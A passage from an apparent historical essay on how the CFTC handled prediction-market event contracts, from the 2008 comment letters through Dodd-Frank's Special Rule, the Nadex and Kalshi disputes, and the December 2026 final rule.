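HedgeStreet was already licensed as a designated contract market and wanted the CFTC to use the same route for event contracts. According to Masse, it told the agency that an exemption would cause many problems and that ordinary exchange regulation was the right way to deal with the risks raised in the release. It also argued that elections are excluded commodities, the statutory category for events that have economic consequences and are beyond the parties' control. HedgeStreet had a commercial interest in opposing an exemption, which would have let competitors offer similar contracts without the expense of becoming a designated market. Masse reported that the company had raised $24.9 million from investors and that a foreign buyer had recently acquired it for $6 million.

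Masse agreed with HedgeStreet about elections but noticed that it did not say whether other events qualified. Of the comments posted by July 6, he found only one, by Jason Ruspini, that discussed events outside politics in detail. He asked the CFTC to extend the deadline to September 7 so that the two sides could answer each other, because most of the interesting comments had arrived in the final week. The index still lists July 7 as the closing date.

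CME Group, which owned the largest futures exchanges in Chicago, also favored treating event contracts as excluded commodities and trading them on designated markets, according to Midas Oracle. A post there, apparently by Ruspini, discussed how HedgeStreet could list an election contract without waiting for the CFTC to settle its broader questions. The agency had wide discretion over options but little discretion to refuse a future that complied with the Act. A future on a candidate's vote share would therefore be easier to list than a winner-take-all option, although the option would be more useful for hedging. HedgeStreet could certify the contract itself or submit it for approval, in which case the agency would have 45 days to decide or extend its review.

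The difficulty with election contracts was the requirement that the event be beyond the parties' control, since candidates and their staffs can affect the result. CME saw no need to ban anyone from trading, arguing that the Federal Reserve helps set interest rates without causing trouble for interest-rate futures. The post considered interest rates a special case and favored low position limits, contract terms covering a candidate's death, and a ban on trading by candidates, campaign staff and members of the Electoral College. It conceded that the ban would be hard to enforce.

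Intrade wanted the agency to treat all operators alike. Its chief executive, Delaney (2008), wrote in *What InTrade CEO John Delaney told the CFTC about event markets* that the company had listed 211,607 markets and had more than 82,000 members, most of them in the United States, but that it was unclear whether Intrade was welcome there. He gave examples of contracts that he thought served both of the Act's main purposes, discovering prices and managing risk. They included contracts on future income tax rates, the national terrorism alert level, severe storms and whether Blu-ray discs would outsell HD DVDs.

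Some of these examples are strong. A company with money in one disc format could lose a great deal if the other won, and a contract on the formats' sales would offset part of the loss. Delaney went further, saying he could make robust arguments that every market on Intrade could serve both purposes. Intrade had more than 200,000 markets, so this is hard to believe, and he did not suggest how the CFTC might separate the useful ones from the rest.

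Delaney was more persuasive about academic markets. Intrade had supplied data to many of the scholars, usually for free, and several had suggested contracts for it to list. He thought it strange that many academics still wanted a safe harbor only for markets like Iowa's. He suspected that they had given up on wider legal reform because they thought it unachievable, and Hanson had given a similar reason for his own choice. Delaney asked for "common goals, objectives and standards for all participants", but he left law and jurisdiction to people who knew more about them.

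Masse argued for commercial exchanges because forecasts need traders, and traders come for entertainment as well as information. The researcher David Pennock had created markets on each search engine's share of American web searches, a subject clearly useful to businesses, but hardly anyone traded on them. The busiest exchanges attracted customers with sports and could then steer them to political markets. TradeSports, for instance, linked to Intrade's markets from its front page. Masse accepted that American law did not allow the CFTC to permit sports markets, so the "InTrade USA" he hoped for could not have used them to attract customers.

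Pennock's experience counts against Hanson's hope for a million small markets, at least if traders have to find one another. An automated market maker removes that problem, because a single informed person can trade with it, but somebody has to cover its losses.

### Keeping event contracts off regulated exchanges

The CFA Institute (2008) recommended almost the opposite of what HedgeStreet wanted. It urged the CFTC not to allow or recognize event contracts on the markets the agency regulated, though it thought the contracts could be useful in managing investments and supported the continued use of existing off-exchange venues. It said that some of the contracts looked like little more than gambling, and that listing them on regulated exchanges might persuade ordinary investors that they were proper investments. It also said that the CFTC would have to define which contracts were legitimate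 and then police them, which would take resources away from its other work. The letter is dated December 3, 2008, during the financial crisis, and the institute added that it was a bad time to introduce instruments that might make markets more volatile.

The Centre had surveyed its members and received nearly 1,100 responses. About 65 percent thought event contracts provided valuable information, and 52 percent thought they could help people hedge specific risks. Only 14 percent considered them suitable for customers' investment accounts, which supports the Centre's warning about ordinary investors.

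The members' answers give less support to the Centre's advice on regulation. The Centre concluded that its members wanted regulators to devote only limited resources to event contracts, but 52 percent wanted derivatives regulators to oversee the contracts directly. Of the total, 29 percent would have allowed trading on established futures and options exchanges, which the Centre opposed, and 23 percent would have kept trading on specialty markets. Another 27 percent wanted regulators only to review and approve specialty markets, or to have no authority at all.

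The Centre recommended that trading on off-exchange venues continue but did not say what would make it lawful.

### Internal markets, dealers and securities

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which represents dealers in swaps and other private derivatives, filed five pages in June. The Coalition for Internal Markets filed one of the longest comments, at 28 pages, on September 2, and Microsoft filed one page seven months later.

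On July 8, six exchanges that list options, including the American Stock Exchange and the Chicago Board Options Exchange, filed a two-page letter with the Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees the trades on those exchanges. The SEC filed its own two-page letter on September 3. None of the CFTC's 24 questions was about securities law, although event contracts can easily raise securities law questions. Intrade listed contracts on company earnings and mergers, and the Act's definition of an excluded commodity includes securities.

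### Contracts on assassination and terrorism

Bell devoted his solo comment to question 14, on banning contracts about assassinations or terrorism. He argued against a ban in Agoraphilia's *Free Speech in Event Market Claims* (2008). He thought it very unlikely that anyone would find it profitable or prudent to commit a crime to win on an event market, and he pointed out that a terrorist could more easily buy oil futures before attacking a refinery.

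He also argued that a ban would violate the First Amendment. A court would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of review, because the ban would single out certain subjects. Bell expected the ban to fail that test because it would stop honest traders along with criminals, it would leave other financial instruments open to the same abuse, and there were better ways to prevent crime.

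A commenter named Jason, evidently Ruspini, replied on Agoraphilia that refusing to approve a contract leaves everyone free to say what they know, and to call the FBI if it is important. He also thought contracts on such crimes would not qualify as excluded commodities, because a trader might be able to control the events, and he reported that CME agreed.

Ruspini's point about speech is strong, because an exchange's customers can publish a prediction without betting on it. His point about control would not settle the matter. Nearly everyone who might trade on an attack has no control over it, and an exchange can't easily identify a trader who does. The Act's general definition of a commodity also contains no condition about control, so a contract that isn't an excluded commodity might still fall under the CFTC's authority.

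Bell predicted in his comment that if the CFTC doubted its power to ban distasteful contracts, it would deny having jurisdiction over event markets at all, to avoid blame for those contracts. He wrote that he intended this result because he did not trust the agency to regulate event markets well.

### Requests that conflicted

The following positions show how far apart the commenters were on the main choices before the agency.

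| Commenter | Does the CFTC have jurisdiction? | Legal route | May operators profit? | Events to bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, July 7 | Left to lawyers | A new and lighter regime | Yes, but a sponsor must cover traders' costs to qualify for the presumption | No list; doubted sorting by topic |
| Bell and 18 others | Only within clear limits | Wider no-action relief, with preemption | Companies may operate, but not charge commissions under that relief | Not addressed |
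| Bell alone | Hoped the agency would deny it | None proposed | Not addressed | None |
| HedgeStreet, by Masse's account | Yes, for elections | Designated contract markets | Yes | No position reported |
| CME, by other commenters' accounts | Yes | Designated contract markets | Yes | Assassination and terrorism would not qualify |
| Intrade | Left to experts | None specified; the same standards for everyone | Yes | Not addressed |
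| Masse | Yes, for elections | Designated contract markets | Yes | None proposed |
| CFA Institute Centre | Opposed formal recognition | Off-exchange venues only | Not addressed | All event contracts, on regulated exchanges |

The clearest conflict was over whether regulated exchanges should list event contracts. HedgeStreet wanted to list election contracts on a regulated market and the CFA Institute Centre wanted no event contracts there, so the CFTC could not satisfy both. It also could not adopt the economists' safe harbor for non-profits while holding everyone to the same standards, as Intrade asked. It could have met that request by exempting any small market regardless of who ran it, but Intrade would have gained little because it did not cap investments.

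The CFTC could have exempted small markets and regulated large ones in the ordinary way. That would have given Hanson and the signers of the joint comment much of what they wanted, and HedgeStreet could have listed election contracts. But HedgeStreet objected to exemptions as such, and Masse called exemptions and no-action letters "false solutions" because they did nothing to make American exchanges busy or profitable.

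Bell's requests were hard to reconcile even with each other. The joint comment asked for federal preemption and wider no-action relief, but a no-action letter does not displace state gambling law. It also suggested that the CFTC disclaim jurisdiction over markets too small for significant hedging, which would have included most markets like Iowa's. Those markets would not have needed a no-action letter, but they could have faced state prosecutors without federal protection. Any operator who used the exit that the signers wanted to keep open could have faced the same risk.

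A Section 4(c) exemption preempts state gambling law, so it could have resolved most of this, at least for contracts structured as futures. The joint comment did not mention it. The agency would still have had to issue the exemption, and so take some responsibility for the contracts that Bell expected it to avoid.

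## Why no rule followed, and what came instead

The CFTC adopted neither a Section 4(c) exemption nor any of the weaker measures it had asked about. In *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice that opened a new round of public comment in March, the agency wrote that it "ultimately did not take further action at that time". It repeated the phrase in its June proposal and gave no reason either time. *Regulation of Event Contracts Markets* (Green and Breggia, 2023), a history by two practicing lawyers, goes straight from the comment letters to the events of 2010. Any explanation is therefore an inference, though some are better supported than others.

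### Possible explanations

The financial crisis is the obvious candidate for why no rule followed. Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, ten weeks after the comment deadline, and the CFTC then had more urgent work than event contracts. The CFA Institute Centre linked the two in its December letter, calling this a bad time for new instruments. But that was one commenter's view, and the case that the crisis was the cause rests on timing.

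A change of leadership may also explain why no rule followed. Walter Lukken, who announced the release as acting chairman, left that post in January 2009, and Gary Gensler became chairman in May. New chairmen often drop their predecessors' projects, but only the timing suggests that Gensler dropped this one.

The commenters did not agree on a plan for the agency to adopt. Green and Breggia describe the letters as generally supportive of the idea that event markets serve legitimate economic purposes, so the commenters disagreed mostly about the legal route. That disagreement would have made a rule harder to write, though agencies regularly write rules after getting conflicting advice.

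There is documentary evidence of an overlap with the SEC, but none that it held up a rule. In 1993 CFTC staff left Iowa's contracts on company earnings out of their no-action letter and referred the matter to SEC staff. The CFTC cited the SEC's 2008 comment letter alongside that episode in its June 2026 proposal. But the overlap affected only contracts tied to securities, which the CFTC could have left out of a rule as its staff had left the earnings contracts out of the letter.

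The conflict with gambling law is the best-supported explanation for why no rule followed. Lukken raised it when he announced the release. When the CFTC wrote a regulation on event contracts in 2011, it agreed that "gaming" needed a definition and referred back to the 2008 release, but still did not define the word. The agency clearly still considered the problem unsolved. But no one involved said at the time that this conflict was why the agency stopped.

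Congress's work on derivatives cannot explain the first year and a half of the CFTC's inaction. The provision on event contracts first appeared in a Senate amendment of April 29, 2010, almost 22 months after the comment deadline, and was not in a draft from two weeks earlier. Once Congress was rewriting the law, though, the CFTC had a good reason to wait.

The CFTC may also have been under little pressure to act. According to the agency, approved exchanges listed an average of about five event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, and an exchange could certify a new one without waiting for a general rule. The agency probably dropped the subject mainly because of the crisis, and was slow to return to it because of the gambling problem and the lack of demand.

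### What Congress decided in 2010

The first test came in March 2010, when an exchange called Media Derivatives asked the CFTC to approve futures and all-or-nothing options on the opening-weekend box-office revenue of the film *Takers*. Later that month, Cantor Exchange asked for approval of futures on the first four weeks of revenue for *The Expendables*. The CFTC approved the *Takers* contracts on June 14 and the *Expendables* futures on June 28.

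In doing so, the CFTC answered part of what it had asked in 2008 about jurisdiction. It reasoned that nothing in the definition of "commodity" suggested that an event could not underlie a futures or options contract. Something with no cash market could count as a "right or interest" under the Act if it reflected economic activity that people might want to hedge. Although the economic purpose test no longer applied, the agency checked whether the contracts were useful because film studios had objected to them. It found that they could serve as a hedge because film industry profits depend directly on ticket sales.

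Media Derivatives also had to deal with insiders. Under its rules, traders with a large position who controlled a film's marketing budget, release date or number of screens had to tell the exchange about those decisions. Studio employees who compiled the revenue figures could not trade.

Nobody ever traded the contracts. The Dodd-Frank Act, the overhaul of financial regulation that became law on July 21, 2010, banned futures on box-office receipts and removed the receipts from the definition of a commodity, which already excluded onions. The CFTC argued in 2026 that Congress had recognized by doing this that the agency was right about the law. That may be so, since Congress had no need to exclude something the definition didn't cover, but it may simply have wanted to end the argument.

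The Act largely settled jurisdiction over event contracts in general. It gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on designated contract markets and defined "swap" to include a contract whose payments depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The agency had asked in 2008 how direct an event's economic consequences must be, and the word "potential" favors a broad answer. The definition also omits the condition, found in the definition of excluded commodities, that the parties cannot control the event. Ordinary customers could trade swaps only on a designated contract market, so a company hoping to serve the public had to take the expensive route of obtaining that designation.

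The Act also added the Special Rule, which lets the CFTC bar an event contract if the contract involves a listed activity and the agency finds it contrary to the public interest. The list covers activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, and similar activities that the agency identifies by rule. Three of the 2008 questions correspond to it, some better than others:

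- In question 12 the CFTC had asked how to tell a legitimate contract from gambling. Congress put "gaming" on the list but did not define it, so the agency gained a power without the criterion it had asked for.
- In question 14 it had asked about assassination and terrorism, and on what legal basis it could ban such contracts. Congress named both, supplied the legal basis and added war.
- In question 15 it had asked about political contracts. Congress did not mention elections, so anyone who wanted to bar a contract on one had to argue that it involved gaming or unlawful activity.

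The only discussion of the Special Rule in the legislative history is a short exchange on the Senate floor. Dianne Feinstein wanted the CFTC to treat a contract as gaming if people used it mainly to speculate. Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said contracts on the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby or the Masters golf tournament "would be used solely for gambling". Sixteen years later, Lincoln wrote to the CFTC that the Super Bowl had strong commercial value because it affected advertising, clothing sales and hospitality.

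The CFTC implemented the Special Rule through Regulation 40.11, adopted in July 2011. The regulation was stricter than the statute. Congress had written that the Commission "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest, but under the regulation an exchange "shall not list" a contract that involves, relates to or references a listed activity. The CFTC could take 90 days to review a doubtful contract. One commissioner later complained in a dissent that the regulation, read literally, removed the flexibility Congress had granted. The agency wrote that it might address "gaming" in a future rulemaking, but it did not propose one until 2024.

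### One market at a time

In the meantime the agency dealt with each market as it came up. In December 2011 Nadex, the exchange formerly called HedgeStreet, certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress and who would win the presidency. The CFTC prohibited them on April 2, 2012. It equated gaming with gambling, compared the contracts to bets on elections and decided that Congress had meant to restore the economic purpose test for the Special Rule. It found that the contracts failed the test because an election's specific economic effects are too hard to predict for the contracts to be useful for hedging. It also worried about the integrity of elections. HedgeStreet had told the agency in 2008 that elections were excluded commodities. That argument placed the contracts under federal jurisdiction, but by 2012 it also meant that the Special Rule could apply to them.

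Intrade had asked in 2008 whether it was welcome in the United States. The CFTC sued the company and its affiliate in November 2012 for offering options to American customers outside an approved exchange. Green and Breggia note that the complaint covered contracts on gold, crude oil, unemployment and economic output, although Intrade also listed political contracts. The affiliate was already under a 2005 order to stop similar conduct. In 2015, a federal court ruled for the CFTC on two of three counts.

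Academics had an easier time with the CFTC. On October 29, 2014, its staff issued a no-action letter to Victoria University of Wellington for PredictIt. This was the nearest thing to the economists' safe harbor. A university ran the market for research and without profit, the contracts covered politics and economic indicators, and no trader could put more than $850 into a contract. Green and Breggia describe that limit as essentially Iowa's $500 adjusted for inflation. They also report a cap of 5,000 traders in any one market, higher than the 2,000 that the CFTC gave.

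PredictIt still fell short of the proposal. The letter protected one named operator, so another university could not rely on it, and it did not displace state gambling law. PredictIt also depended on Aristotle, a political technology company that handled its systems and checked customers' identities. In 2019 Aristotle petitioned the CFTC to create a general framework for event markets under Section 4(c). It based part of its case on research from PredictIt, much as the economists had relied on Iowa.

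Sports came next, in December 2020, when an exchange called ErisX certified contracts that tracked ordinary bets on professional football games. It proposed limiting trading to participants with a commercial connection to the games, such as licensed sportsbooks that wanted to offset lopsided bets. ErisX withdrew the contracts one day before the review period ended. A commissioner later revealed that staff had drafted an order prohibiting them.

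The approach failed in court when Kalshi challenged it. In June 2023 the exchange certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress, and that September the CFTC prohibited them on much the same grounds as in 2012. It added that the contracts involved unlawful activity because many states forbid betting on elections. Kalshi sued. In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington vacated the order, ruling that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. The court did not decide whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest, because the CFTC could not use the Special Rule unless a contract involved a listed activity. The agency dropped its appeal in May 2025.

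### The rulemakings of 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, while the Kalshi case was pending, the CFTC proposed a rule to specify which event contracts fell under the Special Rule and were contrary to the public interest. Mersinger (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Proposed Rulemaking*, agreed that a rule was "long overdue" but voted against this one, which she thought did little more than rubber-stamp what the Commission had already said. Michael Selig, who had since become chairman, withdrew the proposal in February 2026, calling it a "frolic into merit regulation" in the agency's announcement (CFTC, 2026). Formally, the agency said it wanted to reconsider the matter in light of state actions and litigation over its exclusive jurisdiction.

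The market had grown by then. Exchanges listed 131 new event contracts in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the CFTC, and applications to become a designated contract market had more than doubled in a year. The agency asked for comments in March 2026 and received about 3,500, about 300 of them detailed. It published a proposed rule on June 10.

The CFTC set out a test with three steps in that proposal, and an exchange can keep its contract unless the agency finds against it at every step:

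1. The contract must be an event contract, meaning that it is based on an occurrence or contingency that counts as an excluded commodity.
2. It must involve one of the activities on the Special Rule's list.
3. The Commission must find that this contract is contrary to the public interest. Being on the list is not enough.

At the third step, the agency proposed to consider how useful the price is for price discovery and for pooling information, whether the contract threatens the market's integrity, and whether the exchange can administer it. The first factor matters most for the history. In 2008 the CFTC had asked whether the Act recognized information as a public interest, but in its orders against Nadex and Kalshi it looked for hedging and commercial pricing instead. By June 2026 it agreed with the economists that it did, and wrote that the 2012 reasoning about the economic purpose test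 had been incorrect.

It also proposed factors for each type of activity. Contracts on games of pure chance would probably fail, while sports contracts could pass or fail depending on their terms. An article on the financial site Mondo Visione lists the types the agency singled out as riskier, including contracts on player injuries, officiating and sports below college level.

An exchange can list a contract the day after certifying it, and the CFTC can ask it to suspend trading during a review but cannot force it to. People may therefore trade a contract for weeks before the agency finds it contrary to the public interest and closes out their positions. The agency acknowledged this remaining weakness and blamed the structure of the statute.

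On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved the final rule, which amends Regulation 40.11 and adds an appendix to the surrounding regulations, as Newsroom America reported. According to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, the final rule keeps the June framework and takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. By Gayed's account, a contract involves a listed activity only if something that happens in that activity determines the payout. This is much narrower than the 2011 wording, which covered any contract that merely referenced the activity. A contract on control of the Senate pays out on election results, so the Commission could no longer call it gaming just because trading it resembles placing a bet.

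### The proposal and the outcome

The economists hoped that small experiments would prove the case for larger markets. Larger markets instead came about through designated exchanges and a lawsuit, and on most points they are nothing like the markets the safe harbor would have allowed.

| Issue | The *Science* proposal, 2008 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Non-profit exchanges only, and no brokers | For-profit exchanges, with brokers such as Robinhood selling to the public |
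| Stakes | Deposits of perhaps $2,000 a year | Up to $7 million in a single market on Kalshi |
| Sports | Presumably left out | About $6 billion traded in December 2025 |
| State gambling law | Congress should extend preemption to cover a safe harbor | The CFTC claims exclusive jurisdiction, and states contest it in court |

Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025. Gayed takes the sports figure from the text of the final rule, which puts the number of customer accounts at 1.55 million. The sports figure works out to nearly $3,900 per account in one month, against the economists' cap of about $2,000 a year. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the difference in scale, because a person can trade the same deposit many times.

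Despite this growth, scholars still lack the safe harbor they wanted for research. Iowa and PredictIt still depend on individual staff letters. The 2026 rule concerns contracts that approved exchanges list and does not create a cheaper license for a university with a small forecasting project. Hanson's objection to high approval costs still applies to anyone outside an existing exchange, although a licensed exchange can now add a contract cheaply.

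The main dispute is now over state law. States have taken action against prediction markets, and the CFTC has opposed them in court. It filed a brief in a federal appeals court supporting Nevada's opponent, Nadex, whose election contracts it had banned in 2012. In a separate case in 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court described the Act as giving the CFTC exclusive authority over event contracts.

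The agency has also tried to set the boundary by rule. Tupikova (2026) reported in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* that in October 2026 the agency excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed to include event contracts. Without the exclusion, a bet on a football game could count as a swap, because its payment also depends on an event with potential economic consequences. As a result, a person can take the same side of the same game at a sportsbook under state law or on an exchange under federal law.

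### The gambling charge

Critics say this arrangement is gambling under another name. The CFTC came close to agreeing in its 2023 order against Kalshi, where it defined gambling as staking something of value on the outcome of a game, contest or contingent event. That definition would cover nearly every event contract.

Quintenz had already objected to such a broad definition in 2021, in *Statement of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz on ErisX RSBIX NFL Contracts*. If every event contract were a wager, he argued, Congress would have had no reason to list gaming as a separate category in the Special Rule. This is a good argument about event contracts in general, but it does not help much with sports, because a contract on a football game could still fall into the gaming category.

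For sports contracts, the CFTC has relied on other arguments. Congress knew about possible Super Bowl contracts in 2010 and chose to let the agency judge them instead of banning them. Sports events generate billions of dollars in economic activity, so some businesses have risks to hedge. Traders set the prices on an exchange, whereas a sportsbook typically sets its own odds.

The first argument is a sound reading of the statute, but it shows only that the CFTC may allow these contracts. The second fits ErisX's plan better than the current market, since ErisX would have admitted only participants with a commercial connection to the games, and most of the 1.55 million accounts presumably belong to people without one. The third distinguishes an exchange from a bookmaker, but not from a betting exchange like TradeSports, where customers also traded with one another.

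The agency seems to accept that the resemblance causes problems for customers. Gayed reports that on December 3, the day before approving the final rule, the agency proposed restricting advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style displays of odds and credit card use.

The article on Mondo Visione raises the more practical point that offshore platforms beyond the CFTC's reach may keep offering contracts the agency bars at home. Intrade, with its mostly American membership, is a fair example. But this is a reason to legalize sports contracts under some regulator, not necessarily the CFTC. A state gambling commission could use it to argue for licensed sportsbooks.
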